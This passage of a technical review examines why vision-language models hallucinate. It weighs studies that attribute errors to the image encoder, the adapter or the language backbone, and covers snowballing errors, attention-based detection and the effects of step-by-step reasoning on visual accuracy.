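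Reasoning made the squiggle results worse because the model had to describe shapes it had no words for. Qwen3-VL-2B, for instance, described one squiggle as having a "roof-like" top, claimed to find the same feature in one of the options, and wrongly chose that option. It hallucinated the match because it was trying to put visual detail into words. With named items, the model could simply write, for example, that both shapes were stars.

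Next, the researchers taught Qwen3-VL-2B made-up names for the squiggles, using single images so that it did not practise the matching task. Its accuracy on that task rose from 29.0% to 62.8% with random strings such as "0QK2Z2", 70.2% with people's names and 86.0% with names of ordinary objects. Gemma 3 4B also improved with all three kinds of name, but most with the random strings. Learning the names also made the model's internal features for different shapes easier to tell apart, so the improvement did not come only from having a word to write.

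### Does more training on images remove the problem?

Native models lost at most four percentage points in Venhoff and colleagues' test, and the two Gemma 3 models lost nothing. Qwen2.5-VL, which has an adapter but went through multimodal training on more than four trillion tokens, did about as well. So it seems possible to avoid most of the loss without building a native model. But these models differ in size, encoder and training data, and none of these studies trained one model on increasing amounts of multimodal data to see when the gap closed. *Same Task, Different Circuits* found that even models trained on images and text together develop separate circuits, or sets of components, for the two.

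When subjects are less familiar, newer models still answer far fewer questions correctly from a picture than from a name. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2026) asked models about 1,090 regional foods, instruments, festivals and similar subjects. GPT-5.2 scored 67.7% when given the subject's name and 40.2% when given a picture of it. For Qwen3-VL 32B, the scores were 47.1% and 28.1%.

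These figures include pictures that the models did not recognise. GPT-5.2 scored only 44.6% on recognition, so failed recognition alone could explain its whole drop. The researchers also removed picture questions that GPT-5.2 could answer without the picture, which probably lowered its score more than the other models' scores.

A second experiment separates recognition from recall better. The researchers made small changes to three open models so that they correctly named things they had misidentified. The changed models gave the right name for 84% to 100% of the pictures, but correctly answered only 8% to 28% of factual questions about the same pictures. In a sample of such questions put to Qwen3-VL 4B, the change corrected 23 answers, made 29 wrong and left 396 as they were. Producing the right name was not enough to connect the picture with the facts stored in the model about its subject.

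A model with no gap in factual recall may still struggle to use visual detail in other ways. Gemma 3 12B recalled facts equally well from names and images in Venhoff and colleagues' test, but in Shahgir and colleagues' test it matched 72.7% of named shapes and only 40.2% of squiggles.

A small amount of targeted training can help more than a large amount of general training. Shahgir and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-2B to match squiggles in 1,000 pairs of images. Its accuracy on new squiggles of the same complexity rose from 28.8% to 98.7%. Accuracy also rose on mazes, which were not part of this training, from 34.2% to 99.4% on fairly simple ones and from 24.0% to 62.8% on the most complex. The model could not have learned names for shapes it had not seen, so it must have learned to compare shapes visually.

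The improvement from training on shapes without names carried over less well to photographs. Accuracy rose from 36.6% to 52.3% on points with a name, but only from 32.4% to 38.1% on points without one.

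## How much of the error comes from each part?

To divide a model's errors among its backbone, encoder and adapter, researchers have to change or bypass one part and measure the effect. Three groups have tried to locate the errors using different methods, and they disagree. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, gave the language model text instead of a picture and blamed the encoder and the adapter. Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, measured how much information about a picture survives at each stage and mostly blamed the language model. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes LVLMs Hallucinate Less?*, compared models with different parts and linked each part to a different kind of error.

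### Replacing the picture with text

Jing and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 and the language model inside it. For POPE's questions about objects, they gave the language model a list of the objects that people had labelled in the photograph. For attributes and relations, they wrote yes/no questions such as "Is the dog standing on the table?" and gave the language model the labelled objects, attributes and relations as text. The table compares LLaVA-1.5, given the picture, with its language model, given the text.

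| Questions | 7B, picture (%) | 7B, text (%) | 13B, picture (%) | 13B, text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, random setting | 87.4 | 100 | 91.3 | 99.7 |
| Objects, adversarial setting | 85.1 | 99.7 | 84.3 | 99.3 |
| Attributes | 64.7 | 68.3 | 56.0 | 75.4 |
| Relations | 67.6 | 63.2 | 56.4 | 84.3 |

Given the list as text, the backbone answered almost every question about objects correctly, so the researchers concluded that hallucination comes mainly from the encoder or the adapter. But the list reduced the task to looking up a word. If the list contains "fork", the answer to "Is there a fork in the image?" is yes. A word in the list is much stronger evidence than a small, blurred fork in a photograph, so the result doesn't rule out language priors as a cause of errors.

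Using text instead of an image bypasses the encoder and the adapter, but it also means the backbone no longer has to interpret visual features. Text would therefore also remove errors that occur when the adapter delivers everything the backbone needs but the backbone uses it badly. The experiment shows that the errors depend on the image, but not whether the encoder, the adapter or the backbone causes them.

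The results for attributes and relations are less favourable to the backbone. In the 7B model, the correct description raised accuracy on attributes by only 3.6 points and lowered it on relations by 4.4. The backbone got about a third of these questions wrong even though the text contained the relevant information, so it can make many such errors without an image. In the 13B model, the text raised accuracy by 19 points on attributes and 28 on relations, but the complete model had done little better than guessing.

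LLaVA's training also changed how well the backbone handled text. Vicuna-7B answered 92.7% of the random object questions correctly from the list before LLaVA's training and 100% after it, but its accuracy on relations fell from 79.5% to 63.2%. The results for the original 13B model are less reliable, because the same figure, 87.90%, appears for three different tests.

### Testing the encoder and the adapter

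To test the encoder, CLIP, alone, Jing and colleagues paired each picture with two sentences of the form "There is a fork in the image", one naming an object in the picture and one naming an absent object. CLIP matched the picture to the correct sentence 83.3% of the time in POPE's random setting, 87.3% in the popular setting and 86.0% in the adversarial setting. The researchers concluded that the encoder itself hallucinates.

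The complete 7B model scored about the same as CLIP in the popular and adversarial settings, but four points higher in the random setting. The researchers suggest that LLaVA's training taught it to use the features better. The language prior may also be preventing errors, because randomly chosen objects are often implausible, such as a surfboard in a kitchen, and the backbone can rule them out from the context.

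For the adapter, they measured how much information a simple classifier could use before and after it:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(\Phi\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid \Phi)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the set of features and $Y$ is the correct label. $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label without the features, and $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\Phi)$ is the uncertainty that remains when the best classifier of a given type, here a linear probe, uses them. In practice, the researchers compared probe accuracy on three sets of labelled pictures. Accuracy fell most on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, from 71.97% to 70.83%, a relative drop of 1.6%.

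The adapter therefore preserves most of the information about what a picture mainly shows. These tests don't show whether it also preserves the number of kayaks or the text on a small sign.

### Does low similarity show a fault?

Jing and colleagues also found that the adapter's output had a cosine similarity of only 0.03 to 0.06 with the embedding of the picture's caption. They suspect that this poor alignment causes hallucinations, because image features that matched the caption perfectly should work as well as the caption. That premise is reasonable, but it doesn't show that dissimilar features work badly, since the backbone can learn to use visual tokens that don't resemble word embeddings.

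Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Priors*, found that similarity was related to errors. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, it averaged 0.158 for pictures where the model answered all ten questions about objects correctly, and −0.122 for pictures where it got at least one wrong. But low similarity may not be the cause, because crowded pictures are probably harder both to match with a caption and to answer questions about.

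A better test is to train the adapter for closer alignment and check whether errors become rarer. Jing and colleagues did this in three ways, each with a contrastive loss like CLIP's. Average accuracy on POPE was 86.4% before this training and between 86.4% and 86.8% after it. On questions that required knowledge of subjects such as people and famous buildings, accuracy rose from 78.4% to about 84%. The training did almost nothing to prevent invented objects, but it seems to have helped the model connect pictures with stored facts, the step that late recognition can disrupt.

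By contrast, when the researchers improved the encoder by training CLIP further on captions with deliberate mistakes, LLaVA gained 3.0 points on attributes but lost 0.8 on the knowledge questions.

### What survives at each stage

Chandhok and colleagues trained linear probes on features from the encoder, the adapter and the backbone's output, then compared the probes' accuracy with that of the model's written answers. The table shows their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Chance accuracy was about 7% on the recognition tasks, which each had 15 possible answers, and 25% on counting and position.

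| Task | Encoder, probe (%) | Adapter, probe (%) | Backbone output, probe (%) | Written answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 98.0 | 97.5 | 92.8 | 93.6 |
| Dog breeds and bird species | 92.1 | 88.0 | 30.0 | 27.3 |
| Counting from one to four | 93.0 | 94.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| Left, right, above or below | 50.2 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 63.0 |

The encoder and adapter kept most of the detail needed to identify breeds and species, but the model seldom gave the right name. The researchers attribute this to how developers trained the adapter and the backbone together. Only about 1,100 of LLaVA's 665,000 training examples (0.17%) were about dog breeds.

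Increasing the size of LLaVA-NeXT's language model from 7 billion to 34 billion parameters raised the accuracy of its answers about dog breeds from 31.0% to 49.4%. This was still well below the accuracy of probes on the image encoder, which was about 90% in both versions.

### Trained probes and untrained answers

As in the tests with drawings of circles and lines, the probes had an advantage because they were trained on labelled examples, here about 100 pictures of each dog breed and 21,600 scenes for counting. A probe only has to learn that certain features go with label 7, whereas LLaVA has to connect the same features with the word "basset". The drop from 88.0% to 27.3% could therefore reflect a missing connection between features and names as well as a loss of information.

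The probe on the backbone's output had the same training and still scored only 30.0%, so the advantage of training can't explain the whole drop. But a language model's last layer mainly has to predict the next word, so it needn't keep other details of the picture. The low score shows that breed information was hard to read from the output, but it doesn't show where in the backbone that information was lost.

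Without any extra training, CLIP matched pictures directly with the names of breeds and species and was right 77.5% of the time, 50 percentage points more than LLaVA. CLIP has an advantage here because its text encoder was trained together with its image encoder. LLaVA keeps the image encoder but replaces the text encoder with a language model, which has to relearn the connections between image features and names.

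Chandhok and colleagues also trained some probes on randomly shuffled labels, to check that the probes weren't simply learning the task themselves. These mostly scored close to chance, but that is weak support for the method, because no probe could predict random labels for new pictures.

LLaVA-1.5's answers about positions were more accurate than the probe on the encoder. Guessing can't explain this, because Vicuna scored only 25.6% without the pictures. The probe must have missed information in the visual features, probably because the researchers averaged the features of all patches, which obscures where each object is. The researchers instead conclude that the encoder loses spatial information and the backbone partly makes up for it, but the backbone can't recover a position that the features don't contain.

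This reversal also occurred only in LLaVA-1.5. LLaVA-NeXT-7B got 37.6% of the spatial questions right and InstructBLIP got 26.8%, both well below the roughly 50% that probes reached on their encoders. The researchers suggest that training data matters here too, because spatial examples made up about 35% of LLaVA-1.5's instruction data and 26% of LLaVA-NeXT's.

They also take Vicuna's low scores without pictures as a sign that language priors matter little, but the scores show only that priors can't supply the right answers in a balanced test. A model that always expected "left" would score 25% without pictures, and that expectation could still cause errors when the visual evidence was weak.

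### Comparing models with different parts

CoSimUE, a benchmark built by He and colleagues, pairs photographs with edited versions of them. Each pair has a yes/no question whose correct answer differs between the two images. A model has to answer correctly for both, so random guessing would score 25%.

Some edits involve objects that usually appear together, to test for co-occurrence errors. Others are small random changes, to test whether a model confuses things that look alike. Another 100 questions can't be answered from the picture, such as what a car's owner is called. Six language models rated how uncertain each response to these questions sounded, and their ratings add up to a maximum of 100.

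| Model, tested in 2026 | Co-occurrence pairs (%) | Similarity pairs (%) | Uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.0 | 75.9 | 38.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.9 | 62.6 | 70.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 83.4 | 89.1 | 48.7 |
| LLaVA-1.6 13B | 62.4 | 71.8 | 60.0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest accuracy of these four models but the highest uncertainty score. Recognising what is in a picture and expressing uncertainty about what the picture can't show therefore seem to be largely separate abilities. The uncertainty scores are rough, because GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-4.5 were themselves among the judges, and because a vague answer could score well regardless of why it was vague.

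To estimate the effect of each part, the researchers compared versions of the same model. The table shows some of the differences, in points.

| Change | Co-occurrence | Similarity | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6, backbone from 7B to 13B | +1.5 | 0.0 | +3.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5, backbone from LLaMA to Vicuna | +2.2 | +1.4 | +2.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, encoder with higher resolution | +1.2 | +3.1 | −0.5 |
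| LLaVA-1.5-13B, full training instead of LoRA | +6.7 | +1.4 | +0.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B to LLaVA-1.6-7B | +26.0 | +24.1 | +44.8 |

He and colleagues conclude that better language models reduce co-occurrence errors, better encoders reduce similarity errors, and better alignment between the two reduces unjustified certainty. The evidence for these links is thin. The published percentages imply 338 co-occurrence pairs and 174 similarity pairs, so the higher-resolution encoder gained about four pairs of one kind and five of the other. Full training, which they count as stronger alignment, improved uncertainty least.

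The results on backbone size also conflict. The 13B version of LLaVA-1.5 did worse than the 7B version on both co-occurrence (28.9% against 34.9%) and similarity (35.6% against 47.7%). The researchers left this pair out of their comparison of sizes.

The biggest gains came from changing several things at once. LLaVA-1.6 has both higher resolution and better instruction data than LLaVA-1.5. The developers of mPLUG-Owl2 replaced the encoder and the backbone together. Researchers credit GLM-4.5's success to its deeper network, extra attention heads and module for locating objects, but its many other differences from its competitors could explain the result.

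The two kinds of pair may measure the same weakness. Across the 16 models in the main comparison, scores for co-occurrence and similarity have a correlation of 0.98. A high correlation is partly expected because the comparison includes both very weak and very strong models, but there is little sign that any model resists one kind of error and not the other.

### Questions designed around a cause

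Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026) sorted the questions in *ReactBench* by the cause of error each was meant to expose. They removed objects that usually accompany others, such as the wheels of a skateboard, to test for co-occurrence errors. To test language priors, they changed familiar properties, for instance by giving a squirrel quills instead of fur. They tested perception by asking models to find the changes between two images and to count many similar objects.

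| Task | LLaVA-1.6-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (%) | Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed object | 29.3 | 47.0 | 64.5 |
| Altered property | 35.4 | 49.2 | 55.4 |
| Changes between two images | 27.3 | 54.0 | 73.5 |
| Counting | 38.0 | 58.6 | 66.9 |

The 2026 test results for these three models only partly support the researchers' conclusion that progress has been slower on expectations than on perception. Accuracy on removed objects rose by 17.5 points from Qwen2.5-VL-7B to Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, twice as much as on counting. Accuracy improved least on altered properties and most on comparing two images.

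Reasoning step by step also had mixed effects. It raised Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct's accuracy by 8.0 points on altered properties but lowered it by 10.0 points on changes between images and 8.6 points on counting.

As with other counterfactual images, a wrong answer on the first two tasks could come from a strong expectation or from weak visual evidence.

Changing the wording of the questions gives better evidence about the backbone. Zhou and colleagues asked about each removed object in several ways. Average accuracy was 69.3% when the question first mentioned what is normally there, but 31.6% when it offered an absurd choice, such as wheels or chicken wings. The encoder normally doesn't receive the question, so the backbone probably caused much of the difference, though the mix of question formats may also have contributed.

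The researchers then had a language model classify the errors by reading the models' written reasoning. For altered properties, it judged that in 49.8% of cases the models stated common knowledge without really examining the picture, and in 13.2% they noticed the strange property but explained it away. These percentages describe the written reasoning, which may not reflect how the models reached their answers.

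### Why different tasks point to different parts

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of task. Chandhok and colleagues asked about the central object in a picture, while POPE also includes questions about objects at the edge or in the background. An encoder can represent a dog in the middle of a photograph almost perfectly and still miss a fork behind it. So the encoder could be causing many of the errors on POPE even though probe scores for everyday objects are high.

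Identifying breeds requires fine distinctions and rare names, and the main weakness seems to be the connection between visual features and words. Shahgir and colleagues found a similar problem with shapes that have no names. For materials, Zhang and colleagues found that the image itself often leads the model to the wrong answer. The model's expectations matter more for counterfactual images.

We also can't tell whether an error is inherited just from knowing which part of the model makes it. Suppose a backbone can identify a basset from a written description but not from visual features that contain the same information. The failure occurs in the backbone, but it is modality-specific because the backbone wouldn't fail if given only text. Jing and colleagues and Chandhok and colleagues could therefore both be largely right, since replacing the visual features with text removes this kind of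 failure.

### What a controlled test would need

Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt (2026) come closest to a controlled comparison in *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models*. They trained models with LLaVA-1.5's recipe and changed one part or training step at a time. For each picture of a flower, pet, food or other object, the models chose among five similar names. The table shows accuracy with two backbones and two encoders. DFN-CLIP is the stronger encoder.

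| Backbone | CLIP (%) | DFN-CLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 57.9 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 63.0 | 68.0 |

Changing both parts raised accuracy by 10.1 points. The encoder's contribution was 3.3 points with Vicuna and 5.0 with Qwen2, so its share of the total is either a third or a half, depending on which part is changed first. If $A(b,e)$ is the accuracy with backbone $b$ and encoder $e$, the difference is

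$$[A(\text{Qwen2},\text{DFN})-A(\text{Qwen2},\text{CLIP})]-[A(\text{Vicuna},\text{DFN})-A(\text{Vicuna},\text{CLIP})]=1.7$$

When parts interact like this, neither has a single correct share of the error. But these 1.7 points could be due to chance. The researchers' own copy of LLaVA-1.5 scored 57.9%, while the original scored 59.3%, so we would need repeated training runs to tell.

The adapter's training affected the result too. With Vicuna and no separate stage to train the adapter, the better encoder added only 0.1 points. Training the backbone along with the adapter in that stage raised the best combination from 68.0% to 73.4%, as large a gain as came from replacing either part with a better one.

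On general questions about images, by contrast, the better backbone added 7 to 8 points and the better encoder about 1 point or less. But Ghosh and colleagues measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions, so their results don't show how often the models would make confident errors if they could decline to answer. They also trained on fewer than a million examples, far fewer than the developers of recent models use.

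Xu and colleagues measured hallucination in LLaVA-1.5-7B after changing its encoder. The model's average accuracy on POPE was 84.2% with its usual encoder, 82.2% with a weaker one and 86.4% with a stronger one. The stronger encoder removed about one in seven errors, but the encoder's share of the errors could be larger, because a better replacement might remove more. Shrinking the images to 112 by 112 pixels lowered accuracy to 75.1%, which shows that poorer visual information can cause these errors, but not how many of the original errors it explains.

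A full test would change one part while keeping the training data, image resolution and training method the same. *FineViT* (2026) describes a similar comparison of encoders, with the encoders frozen and two sizes of backbone. Researchers would also need the backbone from before and after multimodal training, like the pairs Singh and colleagues used. They could then put the same questions to both versions in text and to the complete model with pictures, let each decline to answer, and compare individual wrong answers instead of totals.

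Interventions inside a trained model can complement such tests. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses activation patching on five models as they answer adversarial POPE questions. This technique replaces selected internal features with those from another run. The results suggest that one pathway links answers to the image and another can lead to errors.

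Outside researchers can't do any of this with closed models because they can't replace the parts or inspect the features. Even developers can't replace the encoder in a native model that lacks a separate one, so they would have to rely on interventions or train new versions of the whole model.

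## How do the errors combine within one answer?

The harm done by an error in one part of a multimodal model depends on the other parts. If the vision encoder misses a detail, the language model may still guess it from what usually appears in such pictures. In a longer answer, one false statement can lead to others, because everything the model has written becomes part of its input.

### An illustrative calculation

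The numbers in this example are made up. Suppose that, tested separately, the encoder records 95% of the details in a picture, the adapter passes on 90% and the backbone correctly uses 90%. If the three fail independently, the share of details that get all the way through is

$$p = 0.95 \times 0.90 \times 0.90 \approx 0.77$$

For the other 23%, suppose the model answers with whatever it expects, and that this is right for a share $e$ of pictures. Its accuracy is then

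$$A = p + (1-p)\,e$$

If the model's expectations are right 80% of the time on ordinary pictures, its accuracy on them is 95%. On pictures where its expectations are always wrong, such as dogs with five legs, its accuracy is 77%. The model loses about 23% of the details in both cases, but on ordinary pictures it guesses four fifths of the lost details correctly, which hides those losses.

The guesses also make improvements harder to see on ordinary pictures. A perfect encoder would raise $p$ to 0.81, which would add 4 points on the unusual pictures but only 0.8 on the ordinary ones. The gap in accuracy between the two kinds of picture can be much wider than in this example, and was about 42 points in the counting tests by Alzahrani and colleagues.

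The parts probably don't fail independently. A small, blurred kayak is hard for the encoder to represent, and any trace that survives is hard for the backbone to use. If the failures overlapped as much as possible, 90% of details would get through, and if they never overlapped, 75% would. The calculation also assumes that the model guesses only when it has lost a detail. But a strong expectation can override a detail that got through, which would push accuracy on unusual pictures below 77%.

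### Correcting the earlier steps

Many questions require several steps, so an early mistake can cause an error in a later step that the model could otherwise have done correctly. *Lost in Perception* (2026) gives examples from physics and geometry in which a model misidentifies part of a diagram, explains the problem wrongly as a result, and then calculates a wrong value.

To measure how much such mistakes matter, Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026), in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, broke ten tasks into 46 steps. For example, a model has to read the dice in a picture before it can add them up. They tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.5 and several Gemini models, giving them correct, wrong or no answers to the earlier steps. The table shows average accuracy on steps that depend on earlier ones.

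| Kind of step | No answers supplied (%) | Correct answers supplied (%) | Share of errors removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 59 | 80 | 51 |
| Spatial | 56 | 67 | 25 |
| Temporal | 46 | 61 | 28 |
| Cognitive, such as planning | 41 | 72 | 54 |

Cognitive steps looked hardest when the models worked unaided, but they became easier than spatial and temporal steps when the models had the correct answers to earlier steps. Much of what looked like poor reasoning therefore came from earlier mistakes.

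Some earlier mistakes mattered more than others. Giving models the correct answer to the single most useful step achieved 84% of the gain from giving them the correct answers to all the steps, and this was rarely the step they most often got wrong. In one task with several views of a scene, giving them one answer raised accuracy from 27% to 65%, although they had done worse on a different step. Adding up the steps' error rates would therefore poorly predict the final result.

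The 54% may be too high, though. Wrong earlier answers also improved the cognitive results of 10 of the 12 models, which suggests that listing the steps helps a model organise the problem. Some correct answers, but no wrong ones, also came with marks such as boxes drawn on the image. On perception and spatial steps, wrong answers lowered the accuracy of all 12 models.

### Snowballing

If a model gets each detail right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, a description with ten details will be entirely correct about 60% of the time. With "snowballing", one false statement makes others more likely, so the errors are not independent. The other 40% of descriptions would then contain more errors than they would if the errors were independent.

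Text-only models also make false claims to support an earlier mistake. According to *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), ChatGPT and GPT-4 answered "yes" or "no" in their first token over 95% of the time. When that answer was wrong, they usually justified it with false claims that they rejected when asked about them separately. A multimodal model can inherit this tendency from its language model, even if the first mistake comes from misreading a picture.

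Zhong, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked models 4,973 questions about pictures, both alone and after a conversation in which the model had supposedly given a description that was false on the relevant point. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy fell from 71.2% to 15.0%, and every other open model lost at least 31 points when asked for a short answer. GPT-4V's accuracy fell only from 60.5% to 52.0%, but it refused about 12% of the questions when asked them alone, which makes its drop look smaller.

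ChatGPT had written those false descriptions. In a smaller test, the researchers used false descriptions that GPT-4V, LLaVA-1.5 and mPLUG-Owl2 had written themselves. On questions that the models had answered correctly when asked separately, more than 59% of the later answers repeated the error.

*MM-Snowball* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 newer models in six-question conversations. The first two questions are ordinary. The third assumes something false, for instance by asking why an animal that is not in the picture is running. The fourth refers to the false detail as "it", the fifth asks for a conclusion based on that detail, and the sixth tells the model to look closely at the image again. The table shows accuracy on each question.

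| Model | 1 (%) | 2 (%) | 3 (%) | 4 (%) | 5 (%) | 6 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.4 | 31.6 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 33.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60.0 | 33.3 | 57.0 | 26.7 | 9.4 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3 | 35.0 | 51.0 | 24.3 | 10.6 | 74.4 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0 | 39.0 | 46.7 | 51.9 | 49.4 | 77.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65.1 | 37.5 | 61.3 | 59.5 | 65.2 | 76.4 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the growing conversation suppresses the visual evidence without erasing it. The recovery on the last question suggests that the evidence was still available. But each turn asks a different question, so the table can't show how much of the change in accuracy comes from the conversation. Accuracy fell on the second question before anything false had come up, probably because that question asks about finer details. Nine of the 11 models did better on the last question than on the first, which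 may mean the last one is easier.

Comparing models on the same question is safer. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5 were almost equally accurate on the first question, but on the fifth Gemini scored 10.6% and Kimi 65.2%. A model that can recognise what is in a picture may still fail to reject a false claim about it.

The same thing can happen inside a single chain of reasoning. *PVFH-Bench* (2026) describes a model that had to locate a newspaper that was not in the picture. The model first called an object "a newspaper or a large magazine", then treated it as the newspaper in every later step. *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) reports that improvements on single questions mostly did not carry over to conversations, so a good score on a test like POPE may be a poor predictor of how accurate a model's tenth reply will be.

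### Why invented objects come late in a description

In long descriptions, invented objects tend to appear towards the end. Snowballing could explain this, but a simpler possibility is that the model mentions the obvious things first and then runs out of things it can recognise.

Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, found support for the simpler explanation in LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen-VL-Chat and MiniGPT-4. They cropped photographs to about a third of their area, which left less to describe. Separately, they put two sentences of description into the prompt and asked for other details. Both changes made invented objects appear earlier. The models also tended to repeat their errors. Across five prompts for each picture, about 70% of the invented objects appeared in more than one answer. We would expect less repetition if invented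 objects came mainly from accidents early in a description.

### The Los Alamos method

Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory and the University of Florida developed a way to detect when a model relies too much on its own text. Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *PAS*, call it the Prelim Attention Score, where "prelim" means the words the model has already written. When the model produces the name of an object, each attention head divides its attention among the image, the instructions, a marker at the start and the earlier output, and the shares add up to 1. The score is the share that goes to the earlier output, averaged over the $H$ heads of one layer:

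$$\text{PAS}(k) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\;\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{earlier output}} A_h(k,j)$$

Here $A_h(k,j)$ is the attention that head $h$ gives to word $j$ when the model produces word $k$. A high score suggests that the object may not be in the picture. The calculation uses numbers the model has already produced, so it adds little computation.

The researchers tested the score on descriptions of more than 10,000 photographs by LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and Shikra, three models from 2023 with about 7 billion parameters. They measured how often a randomly chosen invented object scored higher than a randomly chosen real one, which would be 50% by chance. It did so 85.0% of the time on average, compared with 80.3% for the best rival method, which uses attention to the image.

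The score may not work for the reason proposed. When the model names an object late in a description, it has more earlier words to attend to, so the object's score would tend to rise even if the model used the image just as much. Since invented objects also tend to come late, the score may partly measure position. The score works best in the first layer, where attention to the instructions detects invented objects almost as well (84.7%, against 84.8% for attention to earlier output, on COCO photographs).

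A second, more direct test kept the text but swapped in other pictures, to measure how much the real picture had raised the model's preference for the object's name. The size of this increase separated real from invented objects 82.2% of the time, so the picture contributed less to many of the invented ones. The researchers prefer the attention score because this test requires running the model again for every substitute picture.

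Clark (2026) reports in *Seeing Or Guessing?* that the Los Alamos team presented the method at a computer vision conference in June 2026, and that the method could eventually help check medical images and engineering diagrams. So far it detects only invented objects in descriptions, not errors such as a false colour or a wrong country.

*Same Attention, Different Truths* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in layers 20 to 27, LLaVA-1.5-7B attended to the image about equally strongly for real and invented objects. This challenges the idea that models invent objects because they attend too little to the image. However, the Los Alamos group found a difference in attention in other layers of the same model.

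Wang and colleagues then covered the parts of the picture that the model had attended to most and asked for a new description. About two thirds of the invented objects disappeared, which suggests that the model had misread something in those parts, such as a round ceramic shape as a bowl. The other third remained, such as a microwave in a kitchen without one, which suggests that they came from expectation. This is a rare estimate of how the two causes compare, but it comes from only one old model. Covering part of a picture also changes the rest of the description, so some objects may have disappeared for other reasons.

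### Does reasoning draw attention away from the image?

Models that reason before answering may write thousands of words, and the share of attention that goes to the image usually falls as the text gets longer. This is partly because the image becomes a smaller fraction of the tokens. If a model gave equal attention to every token, an image of 576 tokens would get 85% of the attention after 100 tokens of text and 22% after 2,000.

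Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning*, tested whether the loss of attention to the image matters by removing the image partway through the reasoning. They used QVQ-72B-Preview on mathematical questions with pictures, excluding those it could answer from text alone. Removing the image early lowered accuracy by about 20%, but removing it halfway through lowered accuracy only from 43.1% to 40.9%.

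The researchers take this as a sign that the model relies too much on its own text in the second half. But a model that has correctly copied the lengths and angles from a diagram may no longer need the diagram. The result would be worrying only if the copied details were wrong, because the model would then be unlikely to correct them.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, compared eight reasoning models of about 3 and 7 billion parameters with the Qwen2.5-VL models they came from. The reasoning models hallucinated more on perception tests. As the reasoning got longer, accuracy typically rose and then fell, as Vo and colleagues had found for counting. The best length was shorter for perception than for mathematics. Models did worse when their reasoning was left empty than when they reasoned normally.

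These comparisons mix the effect of reasoning with the effect of extra training, and other tests of similar models give less consistent results. *Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring* (Qian, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that six existing reasoning models all scored below Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MMVP, the test built from images that CLIP barely distinguishes, but above it in POPE's random setting.

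*More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (Tian, Zou and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem of extra training by stopping the same model at different points in its reasoning. It tested R1-OneVision, VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1. Reasoning helped at first, but on two tests that depend heavily on the image, accuracy ended more than 2 points below its peak.

They also had GPT-5 classify Vision-R1's errors, and it judged 55% to be errors of perception and 33% to be errors of logic. They report that stopping earlier could have corrected 32%. This is apparently a share of all errors, since they also say that stopping earlier would correct most of the perception errors. As they acknowledge, the measure is loose, because it counts an error as correctable if the model was right at any earlier point. On a question with four options, a model that made a new random guess at each of five points would be right at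 least once 76% of the time.

### Where the reasoning leaves the image

In April 2026, Qian and colleagues looked for the moments when reasoning goes wrong, using 1,700 questions about everyday scenes and mathematics. They measured the model's uncertainty about the next word by its entropy:

$$H(t) = -\sum_{v} p_t(v)\,\log p_t(v)$$

Here $p_t(v)$ is the probability of word $v$ at step $t$. Entropy is zero if the model is certain and rises as more words become plausible.

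More than 70% of the errors came immediately after uncertain turning points, marked by words such as "however" and "therefore". Errors were three times as common around these words as in ordinary description. At the same points, attention to the image dropped in layers 11 to 20. This doesn't prove that the drop caused the errors, since a hard question could cause both the uncertainty and the errors.

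The model seldom corrected itself. Without prompting, it reconsidered its reasoning in only 4 of 63 cases, and when the researchers prompted it to reflect, it corrected 8 of 72. Even when it wrote "Let me check", its attention to the image did not always recover, so such a phrase is poor evidence that a model has checked anything.

As a better test of cause, Qian and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to attend to the image when it was uncertain. Rewarding only correct answers raised its accuracy on the everyday scenes from 68.8% to 69.7%. Rewarding attention to the image raised it to 71.7%, and adding practice in reflection brought it to 72.6%. On MMVP, however, the fully trained model scored 47.1%, about the same as before (47.3%). More attention may not help when the encoder has hardly recorded the relevant difference.

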